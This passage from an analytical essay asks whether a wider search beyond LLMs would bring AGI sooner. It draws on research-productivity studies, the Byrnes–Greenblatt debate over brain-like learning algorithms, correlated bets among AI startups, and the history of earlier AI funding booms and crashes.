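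Setting f to 1 in Davidson's formula gives the same result. Alexander in effect starts by assuming that a new paradigm would turn up in the first year, and his only reason to expect a longer wait is that it hasn't turned up yet. With a more cautious first-year chance of 1/10, the probability of a new paradigm within three years is 3/(10 + 9 + 2), or 14%.

Alexander's answer also depends on which advances count as paradigms. His list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so someone using the rule in 2009 would have expected to wait about 42 more years for the next one, but deep learning came a year later. The last item on the list is the step-by-step reasoning that developers added to LLMs in 2024. If that counts as a paradigm, the rule gives a 25% chance of another one within eight months.

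A new paradigm might not lead to AGI either. The 25% is the chance of AGI only for someone who is sure one more advance of that size would be enough. For someone who thinks that is 50% likely, the chance is about 12%.

### Do more researchers make up for harder discoveries?

Alexander accepts that the easiest discoveries may be gone. But he argues that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast.

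The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They divided the growth rate of something that research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers trying to improve it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise, like those Goolsbee found in defence research, wouldn't count as extra research.

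The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found declining productivity in crop and medical research. For the American economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

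This supports Alexander's claim that adding researchers can make up for discoveries getting harder. Progress in chips stayed steady because companies kept hiring. But it also suggests a modest version of premise four, because a search 18 times larger only maintained the old pace of improvement.

AI might do better, since its research has been growing faster than the roughly 7% a year at which chip research grew. But discoveries get harder once people have made the easy ones, so if more researchers find the easy ideas sooner, they will also run out of them sooner.

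The comparison with chips has limits because making better chips is more like scaling LLMs than replacing them. The search for a new AI design may have become easier in some ways. A student can now use free software to try an unusual network in an afternoon, which would once have taken months of programming.

### New ideas in crowded fields

Extra researchers can also make a new idea harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when researchers published more papers in a subject, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from one year to the next.

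Electrical and electronic engineering is one of their examples.

| Papers published in the year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Share of citations going to the top 1% of papers | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |

Chu and Evans think researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes it hard for a new idea to get enough attention at any one time to spread. If they are right, adding AI researchers could slow the replacement of LLMs even if some of those researchers had better ideas.

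Citations are an imperfect sign of this, because scientists go on citing a standard work long after they have stopped building on it. Large fields also tend to be older and may have settled their basic questions. AI is also a counterexample, since the transformer replaced earlier language networks within a few years, while the number of AI papers was growing very quickly. But the transformer had better scores on established tests and Google's backing. An unfamiliar design from a small university group would have neither, so the crowding that Chu and Evans describe probably harms such groups more than it harms well-funded companies.

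### Ideas on the shelf

Alexander doubts that neglecting other designs will cause much delay. He thinks the large laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms. If scaling stopped working, he expects that there would be a few months of confusion while they tried these out, and then progress would continue. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and a new design could use existing data centres.

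The history of deep learning supports part of this, because researchers returned to it once they had suitable chips. But that took about two decades, and many experts were convinced during that time that neural networks were a dead end, which suggests that researchers may not recognise a good idea even when it is already available.

A few months also seems short for testing. If there were 20 plausible designs and a proper test of each took six months, a laboratory able to run three tests at a time would need three and a half years to test them all. Ten such laboratories could finish in six months, but only if they told one another what they were testing. The search might also start slowly, since the gains from scaling could fade gradually and a company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it would be reluctant to give up.

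Somebody also has to develop the ideas in advance, because a design tested in small experiments for ten years is much easier to scale up than one that exists only as a proposal. Alexander's argument therefore gives a reason to value people who work on alternatives to LLMs now, even if nobody uses their results until LLMs stop improving.

### A different kind of learner

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that LLMs will never become AGI, however much companies scale or refine them. He thinks that AGI needs a different learning algorithm and that the human cortex proves one exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run more or less the same algorithm. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be too complicated.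 Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

Nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of effort and billions of dollars. Byrnes compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that has long carried a $1 million prize. He says that if companies had spent billions on proving it, they might or might not have succeeded by now.

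Most AI investment would then be going to the wrong place. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new design depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a system with this design, and that getting from its first impressive achievements to superhuman intelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work. He hopes the researchers don't succeed soon, because he expects such a system to be extremely dangerous.

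He forecasts that the new paradigm will take "probably 5 to 25 years", though he adds that nobody really knows. He is sceptical that it will take less than five. Alexander's formula gives an advance as important as the transformer a 36% chance of arriving within five years.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He wrote that LLMs also have a fairly simple core, which someone could explain in a 30-page guide, but still took many years of research to get this far. He expects a new design to work badly before it works well, and developers to combine the early versions with LLMs. He thinks somebody with a very large computing cluster would use the design to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

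Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, and he thinks a reflex to imitate would hold back a system that learned as people do. A person who hears something baffling asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it. Greenblatt answered that people learn a lot from what others say and do, and that developers would find some way to use the same data.

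Greenblatt and Byrnes would spend money very differently if they wanted AGI sooner. On Greenblatt's view, data centres bought for LLMs would also speed up the arrival of a new design, whereas Byrnes's view is that data centres hardly matter and a few hundred more people studying learning algorithms might achieve more than tens of thousands working on LLMs. If Byrnes is right, premise four could still be true, but only a small part of the present boom would count towards it.

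Cheaper compute should help the small groups as well. Davidson cites an estimate that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. At the chip speed and rental price assumed for GPT-3, that many calculations would cost about $1.7 million. The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, a company with $1 billion could afford hundreds of training runs of that size.

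### Why 29 companies may not be 29 chances

The number of attempts matters less if they all depend on the same thing. Imagine that each of the 29 neolabs has a 2% chance of finding a general architecture. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁹ ≈ 44%

If the companies all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2%. The table adds two cases in between and shows what happens when the number of companies doubles, with each company's own chance kept at 2%.

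| Chance that at least one company succeeds | 29 companies | 58 companies |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 44% | 69% |
| Five designs, each of which works for everyone using it or for nobody | 10% | 10% |
| A shared assumption with a 10% chance of being true, and a 20% chance for each company if it is | 10% | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 2% | 2% |

The shared assumption could be that gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce AGI. If that is false, every company that relies on it will fail, whether there are 29 or 58. If it is true, at least one of 29 companies is almost certain to succeed, so adding another 29 barely raises the chance of success.

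In the second case, where adding companies does not help, going from five designs to ten would raise the chance of success from 10% to 18%, even if the number of companies stayed the same. Premise four therefore requires a search that is larger and also covers more designs.

The true figure for the neolabs is probably well below 44%, because they share investors, chips and often former employers. It's probably also above 2%, since a system that learns only from rewards could succeed whether or not JEPA works. Even companies working on the same design are not entirely redundant, because one may get details right that another misses.

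### Whether people are still the scarce input

Counting researchers makes sense only if a shortage of researchers limits progress. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips can run 1,000 experiments at a time if each takes 100 chips. Hiring another 1,000 researchers doesn't by itself raise that limit. The new researchers may choose better experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips, but the laboratory will gain less than if it had also bought more chips.

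Davidson roughly compared the value of people and compute. OpenAI had estimated that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score in image recognition 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings. If total AI research grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research was worth about as much as 5.5 doublings of compute.

This comparison makes people look very valuable, but it gives them all the credit for the better algorithms. They found those algorithms by running experiments, and they had far more compute for experiments at the end of the seven years than at the beginning. The comparison also covers only improvements to one kind of system, not the discovery of new designs.

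Compute has since grown much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest system as an attempt, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 15%, nearly twice the 8% he got by counting researchers.

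AI systems that do research could also change the number of researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to judge Claude's share, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

If AI systems counted as researchers, the number of attempts could rise very quickly. In the field with 10,000 researchers and 100,000 researcher-years behind it, if AI systems did the work of another 90,000 people, one year's work would equal all the research done so far, and the field would make 70 attempts that year instead of 10.

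Adding AI researchers speeds up the search less than their number suggests, for two reasons. They run on the same chips that their experiments need, so a company has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. Copies of one model also tend to judge ideas alike because they have the same training. If Claude underrates an unusual design, a thousand copies probably will too, while a thousand people with different educations might include somebody stubborn enough to try it.

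### If LLMs are enough

This breadth matters little if LLMs can reach AGI by themselves. In another comment on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 65% chance that scaled-up LLMs would turn out to be the key paradigm if AGI or the full automation of AI research arrives before 2035. He included LLMs with a lot of reinforcement learning and said he hadn't thought the number through very carefully.

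Suppose there is a 65% chance that LLMs are enough for AGI, and that a wider search would bring AGI four years closer if they aren't but make no difference if they are. The expected gain is then 35% of four years, or about 17 months. If moving people away from LLMs would also delay AGI by two years when LLMs are enough, the expected loss is 65% of two years, or about 16 months, which nearly cancels the gain. Hiring new people to work on other designs avoids that loss, but only if they don't take compute away from LLMs.

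LLMs could also make a wide search by human researchers less important without becoming AGI themselves. If they get good enough at research to invent and test new designs, the date of AGI will depend mainly on how soon they reach that point, and improving LLMs will have been the fastest way to find the design that replaces them. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries. Anthropic's figures suggest that LLMs already do more than that, though improving an LLM is probably much easier than inventing a design to replace it.

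## What earlier funding booms did to AI research

AI research had two earlier funding booms, in the 1960s and the 1980s. Governments started both, and both times most of the money went to symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. Neural networks, the basis of every LLM, received far less. These booms are the closest thing to a historical test of whether investment brings a general architecture sooner, but there were only two, and computers improved enormously between them.

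### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network, with US Navy money. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, it had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold.

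Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights can't learn certain simple distinctions. One is whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, the perceptron should switch on for either input alone but not for both or neither, so the weights w₁ and w₂ have to satisfy

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

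The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ. Because θ can't be negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the third condition, so no such weights exist.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. But in 1969 researchers had no good way to train a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgement" was that adding layers would be "sterile", and they left the question to others.

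Much of the field took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general could not work. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Olazaran (1996) argues that this reading became the accepted history because it justified the leaders of symbolic AI and the way money was allocated within it, at a time when symbolic AI was establishing itself as a field. Papert (1988) later protested that more than half the book had reported things perceptrons could do, and wrote that the standard history had given him a role in "a romantic story". Neural networks were popular again by then, so he had some reason to play down his part in their earlier decline.

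### Who stopped, and why

Most of the American researchers who could have answered Minsky and Papert had already left neural network research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved to trace the three main groups. Bernard Widrow's group had run into trouble with its neural network machines in the mid-1960s and turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks when funding for its Minos machine ran out in 1966, and moved to robotics based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in 1971.

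The SRI group is one of the clearest cases of money changing what AI researchers work on. Its members stayed at the institute and took up the design that had funding. Widrow's group is a weaker example because its members left for a subject where their methods were already working.

Rosenblatt relied mainly on the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff was one of the officials who funded AI. Denicoff told Olazaran that his office could offer around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never got ARPA money. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt wasn't promising a large practical pay-off. Another official recalled that Rosenblatt's involvement in the peace movement had kept him from getting a security clearance.

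A colleague at Cornell, however, recalled that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and lost it after the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted military funding to research with direct military relevance. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the money stopped.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review. Computers were too expensive for most researchers, and the laboratories ARPA favoured also controlled much of the access to them. A few officials and professors therefore had more say over the direction of the field than any single investor has today.

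### Did this delay neural networks?

ARPA's preference for symbolic AI may not have delayed progress by twenty years, because the hardware of the time may have been inadequate for larger neural networks. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's early work at the Office of Naval Research, thought a bigger perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the 1960s. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point about chips. Conventional computers reuse a small piece of silicon for every step of a program, whereas hardware built as a neural network needs a lot of silicon working at once, which would have been unaffordable.

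In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calculated that simulating the brain in real time would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every five years, such a machine would cost $3 million in around 2015. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field, arrived in 2012 and ran on ordinary graphics chips, so researchers needed far less computing power than a whole-brain simulation would.

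More funding could still have helped. Bell Labs had neural networks reading handwritten digits in the second half of the 1980s, on the computers of the time, and the method for training several layers was older than that. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1970s, somebody might have used that method to train such a network several years earlier, though a modern LLM would have been out of reach whatever ARPA did.

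Denicoff had a theory that any funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, because researchers soon use up their bright ideas and further progress is much harder. He had heard many scientists plead for just one more year and one more million dollars. This sensible-sounding theory would have badly misled a funder deciding when to stop supporting neural networks, whose best results came some fifty years after the Navy's first grant.

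### The boom of the 1980s

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for AI. Olazaran gives its budget as $850 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the actual investment was ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and that the project employed around 100 young engineers. Either the project received about half the announced budget, or the two figures count different things.

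The ministry chose logic programming, a form of symbolic AI in which a program consists of facts and rules. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of a parent of Z. To find Anna's grandchildren, the computer looks for her children and then for theirs. Several processors can search different branches of the family at once, and the Japanese engineers designed machines for this kind of parallel search.

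Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project's use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software together, and its large gains from parallel processing. But the computer industry developed in a different direction, and few people outside the project had a use for its machines. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, consider it unfair to blame the project for its lack of commercial results, because its main purpose was basic research that would benefit the world.

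The original plan partly supports both sides. Shapiro (1992) reread a report he had written ten years earlier, which said the project's ultimate goal was to produce systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. The project was also meant to do original research and answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas, and it did better at this than at producing the systems.

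The project's largest effect on AI may have been abroad. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading builder of symbolic AI systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. In 1983 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose promises to Congress included self-driving military vehicles. American companies formed a research consortium, Britain launched the Alvey programme, and Europe launched ESPRIT. Although several governments were competing, much of the money supported the same approach, the one Feigenbaum was recommending.

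### Expert systems

That approach was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. An engineer interviews the specialist, turns the answers into rules, runs them on test cases and asks the specialist about the mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, began with 480 rules and worked out which parts the computer maker DEC had to supply for each customer's order. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

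Startups multiplied so quickly that one founder remembered a new one appearing almost every week. Customers then found that systems meant to replace experts needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each per year, they would have cost about $6 million, well below the savings DEC claimed, so XCON was probably worth having. A smaller company with fewer orders couldn't spread the cost as widely, and the boom had made AI specialists scarce and expensive.

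Cyc was a more direct attempt at general intelligence. Its founder, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. Communications of the ACM reports that the American consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million, though these figures seem too high for one project and may describe the whole consortium. By his estimate, that many researchers would have finished in five years. Forty years later, Cyc has about 30 million rules and still cannot do what Lenat hoped.

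The 1980s therefore count against premise four. Governments and investors funded a much larger search, some of it openly aimed at general intelligence, but it produced useful products rather than a general architecture. DARPA's speech recognition research went well, and later vehicles built on the self-driving research it funded at Carnegie Mellon. But almost nothing in today's LLMs comes from expert systems.

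The boom also influenced what students learned. Patrick Winston of MIT wrote the textbook that most AI courses used, and he did not mention neural networks in it. Elaine Rich, who wrote its main rival in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. But the effect faded fairly quickly. One student at Manchester University in the early 1990s learned mostly symbolic AI and expert systems, while those who enrolled a year after him studied neural networks in their second-year courses.

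### When the money ran out

The cuts of the 1970s hurt the best-known laboratories much more than the field as a whole. In the United States, Congress stopped ARPA from funding work without a military purpose. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973 that the Science Research Council had commissioned to justify withdrawing money from an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. Yet membership of the main American society for AI, a branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership reflects interest more than jobs, but growth this large makes it unlikely that the field was collapsing.

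AI researchers also continued to train. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, finished a PhD in AI at Edinburgh in 1978, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

The collapse of the late 1980s was more serious. Investors stopped backing AI startups. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to high-performance machines for numerical work. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

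Communications of the ACM found no sign that established AI professors had left in large numbers. In companies, people who had built expert systems often kept building rule-based programs but called them "business logic". Peter Hart's career shows how researchers can follow funding through several of these changes. He worked on robots at SRI, turned to expert systems when ARPA's robotics funding dried up, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and co-founded an expert-systems startup in 1983.

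Research became more varied after the crash. Some researchers built simple robots that reacted to their surroundings without planning, and others bred programs by a process loosely modelled on evolution. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which store beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, became a standard tool. Two conferences had once dominated the field, but by the early 2010s AI researchers were spread over about a dozen.

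The most successful alternatives were older than the crash, so their rise is weaker evidence than it seems that a crash can lead researchers to explore a wider range of approaches. Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s. IBM had been developing statistical speech recognition since the 1970s, funding it from its computer business and training it partly on 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. Hinton and two colleagues published their influential paper on training networks with several layers in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. The crash discredited the leading approach, and researchers then paid more attention to work that had already been funded.

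### How deep learning survived

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Canada's research council helped support him there. In 2004 he and several colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn. Its early members included Yann LeCun, and its first summer school in 2005 took 28 participants, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

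CIFAR reportedly committed about $10 million to the programme over ten years. One of the recent $300 million job offers was worth 30 times as much. CIFAR's money covered only part of the cost of developing deep learning, because universities paid the members' salaries and other funders paid for much of their research.

Companies had also kept research on neural networks going. Bell Labs began applying them to handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using images of postcodes from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech. Within months they had matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

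Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which naturally emphasises its own part. Other groups, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland, were also developing neural networks, and deep learning might well have succeeded without the Canadian programme. The programme seems to have mattered most because it brought together researchers scattered across universities and gave them students. Its summer school now has more than 2,700 alumni.

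AlexNet, which Hinton built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012. Google bought Hinton's startup in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. From then on, companies supplied large datasets, thousands of chips and most of the salaries, and they turned a method for recognising images into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

Large investments have paid for new ideas as well as for scaling up ideas that came from small grants. Google's researchers invented the transformer five years after AlexNet, with plenty of company money behind them. Sutskever, quoted in the publication Transformer, describes 2012–2020 as an age of research and 2020–2025 as an age of scaling, so on his account the first eight years of heavy investment were mostly a search for better methods. Small funders paid for work on neural networks when most experts thought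 they were a dead end, which companies rarely did. Bell Labs is a partial exception, since it had a practical use for them.

### The ideas that stayed neglected

People remember Hinton's persistence because he turned out to be right. Other researchers persisted just as long with designs that have not worked so far, but people rarely cite them as a lesson in how to fund science. Artificial life, the attempt to study evolution in populations of competing programs, was fashionable in the early 1990s but later faded as a field. Cyc has had patient support for longer than CIFAR's programme had by the time AlexNet won.

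If a funder had given $10 million to each of 20 unpopular designs and one had become deep learning, that success would have cost $200 million, because nobody could have known in advance which 19 to leave out. That is 20 times the $10 million that would appear in the success story, but less than 1% of the $23 billion that The Economist's 29 neolabs have raised. History can therefore support spending modest sums on many unpopular designs, but it doesn't show that any particular one deserves the money.

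Symbolic AI is now a neglected idea itself. Unreasonable Labs and Ndea, which want to combine it with neural networks, can compare themselves to Hinton in the 1990s, when neural networks were unpopular. But anyone with an unpopular idea can make that comparison, so it doesn't show that their approach will work.

### What a fall in investment would do now

The past offers little support for the idea that if today's large AI companies failed, their researchers would found new laboratories and try more ideas. When the money for Minos ran out, the SRI group moved to an approach that still had funding. After the crash of the late 1980s, investors did not want to back new AI companies. Researchers such as David Silver have left large companies to work on other designs during a boom, when they could raise $1 billion.

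After a crash, thousands of researchers might be looking for investors at once, when few are interested. Many good researchers have never raised money or run an organisation. A large laboratory brings together researchers, managers, money and a common goal, and its former employees might not be able to recreate that even if most of them stayed in the field.

The effect would depend heavily on who lost their funding. The table shows three ways the imaginary field of 10,000 researchers and seven designs could shrink to 5,000 people.

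| | On LLMs | On each other design | Share outside LLMs | Designs with at least 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 8,200 | 300 | 18% | 7 |
| Every design loses half its people | 4,100 | 150 | 18% | 1 |
| Only LLM companies cut staff | 3,200 | 300 | 36% | 7 |
| Investors abandon the other designs first | 4,700 | 50 | 6% | 1 |

A crash that began with disappointment in LLMs would resemble the end of the 1980s, when the dominant design lost the most, and might lead to an outcome like the third row. If the cause were higher interest rates or more cautious investors, the last row seems more likely, because LLM companies have customers, while most neolabs depend on investors' money and new ones would struggle to start.

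The comparison with earlier crashes is weak in several ways. Expert-system companies had revenue too, but their customers needed specialists to use the products, whereas almost anyone can type a question to an LLM. The largest spenders on AI also earn money from advertising, software and online shopping, and could keep funding some research from those profits, as IBM did with speech recognition.

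The field is also much bigger. Stanford HAI counted 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States. If nine out of ten left, the remaining 22,000 would still be six times the American AI society's membership in 1978. The two counts measure different things, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

A crash today would leave behind a huge number of data-centre GPUs, which can run most neural networks, whereas the expert-systems boom left workstations that were good for little except running LISP. If a glut cut the cost of renting a GPU from $2.50 an hour to $1, a $55 million training run would cost $22 million, and a small laboratory with an unusual design could do more than twice as many experiments on the same budget. The benefit would last only until the GPUs wore out or became obsolete.

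Some AI researchers are now rich enough to pay for their own work, as Rosenblatt never was. Ten million dollars, about what CIFAR spent on its programme in a decade, would employ ten people at $200,000 a year for five years, not counting compute. It is hard to predict whether many rich researchers would do this after a crash, when their shares would also have lost value.
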